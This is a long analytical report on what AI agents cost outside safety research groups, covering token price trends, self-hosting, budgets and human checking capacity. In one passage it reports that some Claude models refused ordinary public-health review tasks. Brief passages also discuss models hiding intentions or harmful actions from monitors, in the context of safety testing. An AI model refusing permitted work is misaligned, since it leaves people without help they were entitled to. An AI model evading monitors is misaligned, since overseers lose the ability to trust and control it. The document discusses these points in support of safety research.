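The month effects, which track price at constant capability, fell by about 40% a year (0.51 in logs), with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Other ways of handling errors in the capability scores, and leaving out six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data, give central estimates between 29% and 59%. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and there was no decline from January to July 2026.

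In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, according to *EEGAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that analyze brain recordings. GPT-6.2 Sol now costs $2 and $10. But prices can also rise. *Scout Before You Route* (2026), a study of how to choose between models, found that the rate for DeepSeek V4 Flash had roughly doubled between two rounds of data collection.

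A lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower price per task, because a new model may use more tokens. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but the paper's November 2026 revision withdraws the original result. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. The revision reports three series, of which two rise and one falls, depending on the method and the months covered. None of these trends is statistically distinguishable from no change.

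### The price of a fixed level of performance

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) avoided part of this problem by calculating the cost of running a whole benchmark. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. They estimated how fast that cost fell from April 2024 to November 2025 for models with the same score. Their main analysis leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost.

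| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost | 90% interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

This is the basis for the common claim that a given level of performance gets five to ten times cheaper each year. The evidence is weakest for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark closest to what research agents do. The interval around its estimate includes values below 1, which would mean that costs had risen. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model, costs fell less each year, by factors of 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6.

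By one estimate, better algorithms cut prices roughly 3-fold a year, and cheaper hardware and competition account for the rest of the decline. The algorithmic estimate comes from open-weight models, which many companies can host, so it probably reflects technical progress more than shrinking profit margins.

In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling even faster, by a factor of 13 a year. The study, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, tracks the cheapest model that reaches each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives an example from GPQA Diamond, where OpenAI's o3 reached a certain score at about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score at $0.0004 per question.

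The cost of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, costs initially drop by 66% a quarter, slowing to 32% after two years. Even at the slower rate, costs fall almost 5-fold a year. The early drop may be faster because the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors catch up.

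Zhu's 40% equals a fall of only 1.7-fold a year. The index averages over the whole market, while the other two studies follow the cheapest suitable model and count the tokens it uses. A group would have to keep switching models to get the savings those two studies describe. Developers may also train models specifically for well-known benchmarks, which would make the cost of passing a test fall faster than the cost of useful work.

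### A $15,000 project, one and two years later

Suppose a project needs $15,000 of model use today. The table shows what it would cost if each trend continued.

| What the group buys | Yearly change | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 7% fall | $14,000 | $13,000 |
| The same capability, at the market average | 40% fall | $9,000 | $5,400 |
| The same benchmark performance, low estimate | 5-fold fall | $3,000 | $600 |
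| The same benchmark performance, high estimate | 10-fold fall | $1,500 | $150 |
| The best performance available | 3-fold rise | $45,000 | $135,000 |

The second row assumes that token use stays the same. None of the rows includes the cost of having researchers check the results, and researchers' pay isn't falling. Checking the Purdue papers would cost at least $64,000, so a 5-fold fall in model prices would cut their total cost from about $79,000 to $67,000, or by 15%.

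Waiting still makes sense for routine, well-specified work that has no deadline. A group with 10,000 documents to classify could save most of the model cost by waiting a year, though it would need to run a new pilot to confirm that the cheaper model works well enough.

### Why the newest model doesn't get cheaper

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best-performing model on each benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, even as token prices fell. The last row of the table uses the low end of that range. In their example, prices fall 10-fold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computation, so the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one.

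These rates are a poor basis for a forecast because only five to seven models set records on each benchmark. If costs rose 18-fold a year, the $15,000 project would cost nearly $5 million after two years, which no small group would pay. For budgeting, the rates show only that the newest performance isn't getting cheaper.

If the group needs the best model for its $15,000 project this year, it will probably need that model's successor next year. By then, the old model's performance may cost $3,000, but the group will no longer want it. If the successor costs about as much per token and uses as many tokens, the group will get better research but still pay $15,000. A new flagship can be cheaper on the same tasks, as OpenAI reports for GPT-6.2 Astra, but the saving disappears if the group uses it to attempt longer and harder ones.

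Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarizes Toby Ord's argument that this burden will last. Developers have improved recent models largely through reinforcement learning, which trains a model on attempts that earn rewards. Ord thinks this helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer outputs, so customers pay for the gain every time they run the model. He estimates that matching the benefit of 100 times more computation when running a model would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

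Epoch AI replies to Ord that the cost of reaching a given capability falls fast and that there is little data on reinforcement learning. Ord and Epoch AI could both be right, because Epoch AI is describing performance that already exists and Ord is describing the next improvement. A group that can work with last year's performance has reason to be optimistic about costs, but one that needs better performance should expect to keep paying for it.

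*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, separates agents that cost more because they do larger tasks from agents that cost more because they use more compute on the same task. Suppose an agent does a one-hour task for $5 and next year's agent does a ten-hour task for $50. If a person costs $50 an hour, both agents cost a tenth as much as a person, and the bill has grown only because the task has. If next year's agent instead needs $50 for the one-hour task, it costs as much as a person.

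Lower prices don't close the gap between outside groups and developers, since developers' costs fall as well. A group that saves money by staying a year behind the best models misses a year of capability gains. Epoch AI's capability index for the best models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering.

### How far behind open-weight models are

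Open-weight models offer another way to save money. Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates that these models are between a few months and a year behind the best closed models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* suggests that the gap has recently widened. On the Arena leaderboard, where people compare answers from two models, the top closed model led the top open-weight one by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024.

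The leading closed model had a rating of 1,503, so a 3.3% gap is about 50 points. Under the standard formula for such ratings, it would win about 57% of direct comparisons. That advantage is small for a single answer but can matter more over a long run. For example, an agent that avoids a fatal mistake on 99.5% of its steps gets through 200 steps 37% of the time, compared with 13% for an agent that avoids one on 99% of its steps.

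Open-weight models do best on moderately hard work. When Gundlach and colleagues plotted cost against errors on GPQA Diamond in November 2025, open-weight models offered the best value at low and medium cost, while closed models had the lowest error rates. Open weights are of limited help to a group that can't afford to run them, and *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that they become somewhat less important if performance depends more on computation at the time of use.

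### An open-weight research agent at $0.52 a topic

*RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of model on a research task. TREC is an annual evaluation of search systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For each of 119 topics, an agent had to search a collection of about 563 million documents and write a report of up to 1,024 words with citations.

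One agent ran on GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, another on GPT-5.6 Sol, and a third on GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's cheaper model. NIST scored each report by the share of important points it covered.

| Measure | GLM-5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per topic | $0.52 | $2.82 | $0.04 |
| Searches per topic | 12.7 | 31.4 | 11.7 |
| Tokens per topic | 421,000 | 710,000 | 216,000 |
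| Vital points covered, first 17 topics | 85% | 89% | 83% |
| Vital points covered, next 25 topics, human-written list | 55% | 68% | 63% |
| Vital points covered, same 25 topics, machine-written list | 29% | 65% | 39% |

The GLM-5 agent cost less than a fifth as much as the one on Sol, which cost about 3.2 times as much per token and used 1.7 times as many tokens. At the current prices of GPT-6.2 Sol, the Sol agent's tokens would cost just under $1, less than twice the GLM-5 agent's $0.52.

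The preferences of NIST's human assessors differed from the automatic scores. On the first 17 topics, they preferred the GLM-5 agent on 13, although it had covered slightly less. They leaned toward Sol on the next 25, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The assessors followed different instructions for the two sets, so the reversal is hard to explain. The GLM-5 reports were easier to read on all of the first 17 topics, but the assessors' preference was no stronger where the difference in readability was larger.

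The open-weight agent also failed completely on one question, about rules for AI in hiring. The review step called for a citation in the opening sentence, but the agent returned only that sentence, and the software replaced the 922-word report with those 21 words. The shortened report scored zero, while the Sol agent covered every point. A simple length check would have caught the error. The costs leave out failed attempts, so a group should expect to pay somewhat more for either agent.

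Over 119 topics, the GLM-5 agent saves about $274, or $2.30 a report. That pays for less than three minutes of a researcher's time at $50 an hour. If someone has to spend five minutes on each report finding what it left out, the more expensive model costs less overall.

Luna's results further weaken the case for open weights. It cost a thirteenth as much as GLM-5 and scored higher on five of NIST's six coverage measures. However, Luna won only 11% of comparisons with the organizers' own system in an automated preference test before submission, and NIST's assessors did not compare it with the others. Another of the team's agents, which ran mainly on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, cost $0.11 and scored lower than Luna on every coverage measure. These results give groups that want to save money a reason to test small closed models as well as open ones.

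Open-weight models did better in *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews*, a 2026 study that compared GPT-5.2 with four open-weight models hosted on the researchers' own H200 GPUs. The models had to select papers for systematic reviews on dangerous pathogens and extract data from them. Kimi K2.5 was best at screening abstracts and gpt-oss-120b at screening full papers, while GPT-5.2 led narrowly on data extraction. Costs differed by a factor of up to 96 between models. None was reliable enough to work without supervision, and the best average extraction score was 0.67 out of 1.

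### Running a model on your own GPUs

A group can buy tokens for an open-weight model from a hosting company or run the model itself. With its own server, it pays for GPU time whether or not agents are using it:

runs per hour = tokens generated per second × 3,600 × utilization ÷ output tokens per run

cost per run = server cost per hour ÷ runs per hour

The first term is how much the server can generate at full load for all agents combined. Utilization is the share of that capacity the group uses.

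Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has 397 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights nearly fill three H200 GPUs, which have 141 GB of memory each. A fourth GPU leaves room for the agents' contexts. At $3 per GPU-hour, the middle of the range assumed earlier, the four GPUs cost $12 an hour, or $8,640 for a 30-day month of continuous use.

In mid-2026, Qwen3.5-397B cost $0.385 per million input tokens and $2.45 per million output tokens through an API, according to *EEGAgentBench*. If cached input costs a tenth of the input price, the 200-call run from the start comes to $1.16. The server breaks even at

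$12 ÷ $1.16 = 10.3 runs per hour

At 100 minutes a run, that means about 17 agents working at once. The next table uses an assumed server speed of 1,000 tokens a second, which a group would have to test on its own tasks.

| Agents at once | Utilization | Runs per hour | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.6 | $20.00 |
| 4 | 7% | 2.4 | $5.00 |
| 17 | 28% | 10.2 | $1.18 |
| 60 | 100% | 36 | $0.33 |

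With a single agent, a run on the group's own server costs almost three times the $7.38 that a run on Claude Opus 5.5 costs. Four researchers with one agent each would pay $5.00 a run, more than four times the API price of the model they are hosting. The number of agents needed to break even with that API price rises with the server's rental price, from about 12 at $2 per GPU-hour to 23 at $4. It doesn't depend on the server's speed, as long as the server can keep up with the agents.

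Caching matters even more. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* found that cached input made up 90–94% of the tokens in its coding runs and 27–38% of the cost at Kimi K3's prices. On a private server, these tokens cost almost nothing extra while the contexts stay in memory. Some hosts may not discount them, and the GLM-5 agent in the TREC study had no cached input. If all input were billed at full price, the 200-call run would cost $8.68 through the API, and three agents would be enough to justify the server.

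Hosting companies can charge so little because they keep their GPUs busy with many customers. *Scout Before You Route* found that hosts charged between $0.17 and $0.60 per million output tokens for the same model, gpt-oss-120b, so comparing their prices is an easier way to save money than renting a server. Self-hosting also takes staff time, and two days a month at $50 an hour would add $800 to the monthly bill.

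A group with occasional large jobs could rent the server for a weekend. Eighteen agents would complete about 518 runs in 48 hours for $576, compared with about $600 through the API. The saving is too small to justify the setup unless the group has another reason to avoid the API, such as confidential data.

With a free computing allocation, hosting would be worthwhile even for four agents, provided the computing center lets a server run continuously. The UK's 10,000 GPU-hour award would keep the four-GPU server running for its full three months, and the group would pay nothing for GPUs or tokens.

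### Which safety research needs the newest models

A safety group should choose the model that does the research separately from the model under study. In Anthropic's August study, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix failures in small open-weight models. A group could study the same small models with a cheaper agent if the scoring program reliably rejects bad ideas.

Open-weight models are the natural choice for studying a model's internals or changing its training. They also suit work that others should be able to repeat, because a group can keep a copy of an open model, whereas a developer can retire a closed one. Older models are good enough for much of the routine work in a safety project, such as labeling transcripts, extracting data from papers and running the first round of an experiment.

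Some topics are easier to study on open models because closed ones refuse to help. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 refused the tasks in the systematic review study, although the aim was to support public health. Groups that study jailbreaks or biological risks may get similar refusals.

Any claim about what the newest models can do requires testing those models. If a group wants to know whether GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out a cyberattack or hide its intentions from a monitor, results from a model a year older can help it design the test but can't answer the question. Safeguards also need at least a final test on a current model, because a monitor that catches an older model's deception may miss a more capable model's.

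Methods for making models safer fall in between. Researchers can develop them cheaply on small models, but the results may not carry over to a commercial model, as happened in Anthropic's April study. A sensible plan is to run most of the experiments on open-weight models and save enough money to test the best one or two methods on a stronger model.

Agents that work on hard, open-ended problems may also need the newest model. For example, only GPT-6 Astra solved any of the Erdős conjectures. If the group waits a year, Astra's level of performance will probably cost much less, but someone else may have solved the problem by then. Waiting is even worse for a safety test of a model already in use, because the developer may replace the model before the results come out.

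## How much agent labor an outside group can afford

At the hourly rates found earlier, $100,000 buys 25,000 agent-hours at $4, about 4,550 at $22 or about 2,630 at $38. An agent-year is 2,000 agent-hours, the length of a person's full-time working year, so this is 12.5, 2.3 or 1.3 agent-years. Agent-years measure running time, not the quality of the work. How much of this time a group can use also depends on rate limits, GPUs and the hours its staff have for checking.

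### Four budgets

The estimates below cover four hypothetical groups, each with a cautious and an ambitious level of spending on agents.

The independent researcher has a grant of $100,000 a year and lives on most of it. Spending 3% of the grant on agents would take $3,000 a year, slightly more than a $200-a-month subscription. Spending 10%, or $10,000, would mean a significant pay cut unless the funder adds the money.

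The university lab with the $200,000 grant described earlier can spend 3% without changing its budget, or 16% if it gives up travel, publication fees and the professor's summer salary.

The nonprofit has eight researchers and two other staff. It spends $160,000 a year on each person and another 25% on rent, administration and travel, for a total of $2 million. Moving 5% of this budget to agents means giving up half a position, and moving 20% means giving up two of the ten.

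The funder has $30 million a year for 60 groups. The Alignment Project is a real example of about this size. According to UK AISI, which launched it, the project has £27 million in funding from governments, companies and foundations, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and has announced its first 60 grantees. A 10% share would give each group $50,000 a year for agents. The ambitious share of 60% comes from a proposal for large automation grants, discussed at the end of this section.

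| Group | Spending on agents | Agent-hours at $4 (agent-years) | At $22 | At $38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent researcher | $3,000 (3%) | 750 (0.4) | 136 (0.07) | 79 (0.04) |
| | $10,000 (10%) | 2,500 (1.3) | 455 (0.2) | 263 (0.1) |
| University lab | $6,000 (3%) | 1,500 (0.8) | 273 (0.1) | 158 (0.08) |
| | $32,000 (16%) | 8,000 (4) | 1,455 (0.7) | 842 (0.4) |
| Nonprofit of ten | $100,000 (5%) | 25,000 (12.5) | 4,545 (2.3) | 2,632 (1.3) |
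| | $400,000 (20%) | 100,000 (50) | 18,182 (9.1) | 10,526 (5.3) |
| Funder | $3 million (10%) | 750,000 (375) | 136,364 (68) | 78,947 (39) |
| | $18 million (60%) | 4.5 million (2,250) | 818,182 (409) | 473,684 (237) |

The hourly rate affects how many agent hours a group can afford more than the share of the budget does. Lowering the rate from $38 to $4 an hour gives a group 9.5 times as many hours, while moving from the cautious to the ambitious budget gives three to six times as many. The $4 rate fits an agent that runs at standard speed with a moderate context, while the $38 rate better fits the way OpenAI's researchers work. A group should therefore measure its own hourly cost before giving up a position.

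With discounted plans, the smaller budgets can buy much more model use. If Anthropic accepted the nonprofit into its plan for scientists, ten Premium seats would cost $1,800 a year and, on the earlier estimate, provide about $80,000 of model use.

### Rate limits and GPUs

Groups of this size rarely hit rate limits. At $4 an hour per agent, $400,000 pays for 11 agents running around the clock for a year, or 50 running for a 2,000-hour working year. Fifty agents working at the pace of the 200-call run use 11 million tokens a minute, below the 40 million that OpenAI's top tier allows.

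Monthly spending limits are more of a nuisance for the lab. Spread evenly, $6,000 a year is $500 a month, which is the limit of an Anthropic Start account, so the lab would need a higher tier to spend two months' money on one large run. For a researcher on a subscription, the weekly cap limits how fast the work can go. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that most of the calendar time for their runs went to waiting for caps to reset.

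The funder would hit the limits only if it bought everything through one account, because it would then spend $1.5 million a month, more than seven times the top standard limit at either company. To avoid the limits, it could negotiate a contract or let each of the 60 groups spend $25,000 a month through its own account.

GPUs can use up the money much faster. If a group rents them,

agent-hours = budget ÷ (token cost per hour + GPUs per agent × price per GPU-hour)

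With tokens at $4 per agent-hour and GPUs at $3 an hour, the nonprofit's $100,000 buys 25,000 agent-hours if the agents need no GPUs. In Anthropic's August study, training used about a third of a GPU per running agent, and at that rate the budget would cover about 20,000 hours. If each agent keeps one GPU busy the whole time, the budget covers 14,300 hours, and with eight GPUs per agent it covers 3,600.

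A lab with free access to a university cluster can run short of GPUs before it runs short of money. The agent in Dublin used 2,400 GPU-hours over about 170 hours of activity, or about 14 GPU-hours per agent-hour. At that rate, two GPUs running all year could support about 1,240 agent-hours, fewer than the 1,500 that $6,000 buys at $4 per agent-hour.

### How much output each group can check

The last limit is the time people have to check the agents' work. The two best-documented cases give very different estimates of how much model use a person can keep up with. At three days per item, the Purdue researchers would need 1,272 hours to check output that cost about $15,000 at API prices, or $12 of tokens per hour of checking. The agents in the NeurIPS study spent about $1,200 per paper, which is $75 of tokens per hour of checking if an expert needs two days to grade each paper.

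The next table assumes that researchers spend half of a 2,000-hour year on checking, and that the lab's two students do all of its checking. Half is a large share, but an internal Anthropic study, summarized in *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), found that in some teams, reading everything that interactive Claude sessions produced could fill more than half the working week. For the funder, the table uses the nonprofit's cost of $250,000 per researcher, including support staff.

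| Group | Spending on agents | Tokens it can check, theory papers | Tokens it can check, experimental papers | What runs out first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent researcher | $3,000 | $12,000 | $75,000 | Money |
| | $10,000 | $12,000 | $75,000 | Money |
| University lab | $6,000 | $24,000 | $150,000 | Money, or GPUs if agents train large models |
| | $32,000 | $24,000 | $150,000 | Checking for theory, GPUs or money for experiments |
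| Nonprofit of ten | $100,000 | $94,000 | $600,000 | Checking for theory (narrowly), money for experiments |
| | $400,000 | $71,000 | $450,000 | Checking for theory, money for experiments (narrowly) |
| Funder | $3 million | $1.3 million | $8.1 million | Checking for theory, money for experiments |
| | $18 million | $0.6 million | $3.6 million | Checking |

A group with a larger token budget is more likely to run out of time to check output before it runs out of tokens. When the nonprofit gives up two researchers to buy four times as many tokens, it can check a quarter less output. Similarly, a $200 subscription gives the independent researcher about $16,000 of model use a year at API prices, which would produce more output than one person can check if it resembles the Purdue papers.

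The column for experimental papers is probably too optimistic, because the graders rejected those papers, and confirming a good result can take longer than finding a serious flaw in a bad one. Automatic tests have the opposite effect, because they let each hour of human checking cover more agent work. In the earlier example, software left people only 20 of 100 outputs to read, so each hour of checking covered $50 of tokens, about four times as much as at Purdue.

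### The scale of use inside OpenAI and Anthropic

In a November update, OpenAI reported that its median researcher's daily token use, at API prices, rose from about $600 in August to $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, it rose from $7,000 to $23,000. The table converts these to annual amounts, assuming 250 workdays a year.

| Person | Tokens per workday | Tokens per year |
|---|---|---|
| Student in the university lab | $12 | $3,000 |
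| Researcher at the nonprofit, $100,000 budget | $50 | $12,500 |
| Median OpenAI researcher, August | $600 | $150,000 |
| Median OpenAI researcher, October | $2,400 | $600,000 |
| 90th percentile at OpenAI, August | $7,000 | $1.75 million |
| 90th percentile at OpenAI, October | $23,000 | $5.75 million |

To give all eight of its researchers the October median, the nonprofit would need $4.8 million a year, more than twice its whole budget.

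The gap in running time is smaller. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per calendar day in October. At that rate, they would run for 8.3 agent-years per researcher over a year. At $4 an hour, the nonprofit can buy 1.6 agent-years for each of its researchers, about a fifth as much.

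OpenAI's agent-hours must therefore cost far more than $4 each at list prices. The calculation that gave a minimum of $38 for August gives about $71 for October on the same assumptions, or $51 if the spending figures cover only workdays. The table of budgets stops at $38 per agent-hour, so it overstates how much agent labor an outside group could buy if it worked as OpenAI's researchers do now.

List prices are higher than what a developer pays for its own use, because they include a margin and the cost of serving customers. If OpenAI's computing costs a tenth to a third of the list price, as in the outside guess about its Navier–Stokes run, the October median would cost it $60,000 to $200,000 per researcher a year. That is still roughly 5 to 16 times what the nonprofit spends on each researcher.

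Two other costs narrow the discount. When computing capacity is short, a developer that runs its own agents gives up the revenue it could have earned by selling that capacity to customers. Developers also pay to monitor their agents. Mink cites OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it covers (*OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*).

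Anthropic has published a count of its agents but not what it spends on them. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If that was the round-the-clock average, they ran for 22 million agent-hours that month. At $4 per agent-hour, an outside customer would pay $120,000 an hour to run that many agents, or about $1 billion a year. The nonprofit's $100,000 would cover 50 minutes.

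Some of those agents were probably idle. Anthropic's monitoring system screened just over a billion agent decisions in August, or about 45 per agent-hour, while Peter Steinberger's agents made at least 106 requests an hour. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If each screened decision was one model call and cost about 3.7 cents, the average in the 200-call run, Anthropic's use would have cost $37 million in August, or about $440 million a year.

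In a sample week in July, about 6% of Anthropic's computing for AI research went to safety, as did about 12% of the computing for research that AI itself carried out. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*, Anthropic considers these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. If the 12% share also applied to agents, about 3,600 of the 30,000 would have been working on safety. The nonprofit's $100,000 would keep fewer than three agents running all year.

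### Affording a worthwhile project

A group with far fewer agent-hours than Anthropic can still do a worthwhile project, and there is good evidence that some useful projects are already cheap. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues used a subscription that cost about $1,200 to formalize the main theorems of seven papers. The winning team in Anthropic's April study cost $18,000, which fits within the lab's ambitious budget. These projects used models that outsiders could buy. Gusev and Bernal Neira used standard agent software and obtained some of their results with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been on sale for almost two months.

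These may be the easy cases. Software could score Anthropic's experiments and check the Lean proofs, while the Purdue researchers have yet to review most of their output. When Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two open-ended questions, experts rejected both resulting papers. The published costs also exclude most of the preparation. If the earlier runs and building the test cost three times as much as the winning run, a project like the April one would cost $72,000. The nonprofit could still pay for that, but the university lab could not.

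The evidence therefore suggests only that a small group can afford useful agent research if it has a question with a reliable test, and that people do most of the work of finding such a question. Nobody has yet shown what a successful open-ended project costs.

Groups can also save money by having agents write less. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate, but did not measure, that turning results into papers took more tokens than obtaining them. They suggest replacing papers with a short record that contains the claim, its assumptions, a link to the proof or code, the search for earlier work and an explanation of what the result is for. That could cut the token bill by more than half, and people would have fewer pages to read.

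A donor may still ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere. *At what level of compute spending will AI Safety research be cut*, a question posted to a forum for people who try to give effectively, compares a safety experiment that needs $5,000 to $50,000 of computing with charities that can save a life for a similar sum. The comparison is fair, but it applies equally to salaries, since a nonprofit researcher at $250,000 a year costs about $5,000 a week.

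### Keeping pace with a developer

An outside group is much less likely to match a developer's total output. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that running the same model with more computation produces more results and lets it solve harder problems. If so, the better-funded of two equally able researchers will produce a stronger body of work, and employers and funders will credit the difference to the researchers themselves. Mink adds that developers can use new models before anyone else, and if their work with those models helps improve the next one, the advantage could compound.

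Developers can also increase their use much faster than grants grow. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives OpenAI's median for September as $1,500 a day, so the figure rose from $600 to $1,500 to $2,400 in about two months. To keep its token budget in the same proportion to OpenAI's median, the nonprofit would have needed to raise it from $100,000 to $400,000 in that time.

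METR has tried to measure how much this use speeds up a developer's progress. In a study described in Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR worked with Anthropic from August to October and had access to confidential data and staff. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If that means 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

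The estimate is hard to verify because Anthropic, citing confidentiality, removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment more than usual. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a future that Anthropic considers possible, in which people still set the direction of research but a company of 100 could do the work of 100,000. This could help small organizations, but at today's prices only a company with an AI developer's budget could work this way. Each person would direct the equivalent of 1,000 workers, which would cost $8 million per person a year at $4 an hour if one agent-year replaced one human year.

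The main reply is that progress grows much more slowly than spending. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess that AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. Running more agents in parallel probably helps less than an equal gain in speed, because some experiments must wait for others and all compete for GPUs. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the models OpenAI tracks have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, compared with Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The difference is modest given how much agent use has grown, though much of the recent work may not have reached a finished model yet.

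The gap in agent labor is very large and still growing, but the resulting gap in research is smaller and poorly measured. Mink points out that OpenAI's report doesn't measure any lead over rivals.

Many safety groups don't need to match a developer's pace. A group that tests a model for deception needs enough agents to run a convincing test, however many the developer used to build the model. Pace matters more when the group and the developer are working on the same problem. Gusev and Bernal Neira expect developers to run agents over whole fields, perhaps a hundred at a time, before releasing a new model, and to publish the output as a benchmark and an advertisement. If each run used as much computing as the Navier–Stokes proof, which by the outside guess cost OpenAI about $1 million, a hundred runs would cost about $100 million. A lab that had used its year's tokens on a problem in one of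 those fields could easily find that the developer had solved it first.

Outside groups can reduce that risk by choosing questions where their independence is valuable. A developer can audit its own models with far more agents than a nonprofit can, but readers have good reason to want a second opinion from people the developer doesn't employ.

### Whether good researchers are scarcer than money

Some evidence from AI developers suggests that research is limited more by people than by tokens. OpenAI's researchers have very large token budgets, yet they still supply most of the ideas. According to Infobae, the pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea they identified in GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, but the researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all of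 theirs. Staff also complained that agents lacked research taste and produced sloppy work that needed close review.

At Anthropic, the share of interactive sessions spent on setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today. In a survey of 637 American and British scientists cited by Gusev and Bernal Neira, 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

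But people with almost unlimited tokens will naturally run out of something else first, so this evidence applies better to a well-funded nonprofit than to a student with $3,000 a year. The student could check several times as much agent output as that money buys.

OpenAI's staff also value agents highly. When the company asked 101 people in its research organization what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The median answer to a separate question about computing power was 30%. For the ten-person nonprofit, 40% would be four people, twice as many as in its ambitious budget. The headcount question was hypothetical, so nobody had to choose which colleagues would leave. It also covered only three months, and a team can postpone hiring and training for that long without much harm.

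People's advantage may not last, either. One OpenAI researcher had no confidence that humans would stay ahead at generating ideas for long. Gusev and Bernal Neira see no reason to expect agents to remain worse than people at judging whether a result is new or useful. If they are right, people will be able to check the output of more tokens per hour, and money will become the limit for more groups.

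A funder that pays for tokens instead of junior staff could save on salaries now, but there is a serious risk that outside groups will have too few people able to check agents' work in five years. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that the cheapest way to get results may be one experienced person with a large computing budget, but experienced researchers start as junior ones. At Anthropic, junior people fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires between January 2025 and June 2026, though the company was also growing quickly and changing its structure, so AI may not be the main cause.

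For now, independent researchers and university labs mostly lack money, and a few thousand dollars of credit would help them. Nonprofits and funders are more likely to lack people who can choose questions, build tests and recognize a bad result.

### Grants for automated safety research

*There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, an essay written in a personal capacity by a member of the safety organization Apollo Research, argues that funders should be willing to spend far more on agents. The author thinks very capable AI may arrive soon and that ordinary hiring can't absorb enough money in time. The essay proposes that funders aim to spend $1 billion to $50 billion a year on AI safety over the next two to three years. For comparison, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing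 AI risk in 2020.

Under the proposal, the funder releases the money in stages. A group first describes an automated method that it thinks will produce more safety research as spending rises. The group and the funder then agree on a measure of success, such as the number of distinct, serious flaws that agents find in a model and experts confirm. If the results keep improving as spending rises, the funder quickly makes a larger grant. The last column of the table uses the nonprofit assumptions above, with $250,000 per researcher and half of each researcher's time spent on checking.

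| Stage | Total grant | Computing | Staff and other costs | Computing per hour of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the method scales | $5 million | $3 million (60%) | $2 million | $375 |
| Expand it | $14 million | $10 million (71%) | $4 million | $625 |
| Run it at full scale | $108 million | $100 million (93%) | $8 million | $3,125 |

At Purdue, each hour of checking covered work that used about $12 of tokens. Under the largest grant, each hour would have to cover about 260 times as much spending on computing, including GPUs. That is possible only if software does nearly all the checking and people look at a small sample.

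The author's preferred topics fit this requirement. In monitoring research, for example, some agents try to hide harmful actions and others try to catch them, so a program can count each side's successes. The author is much less sure about conceptual research, such as working out how a model might come to deceive its developers, because current models do it badly and it is hard to grade.

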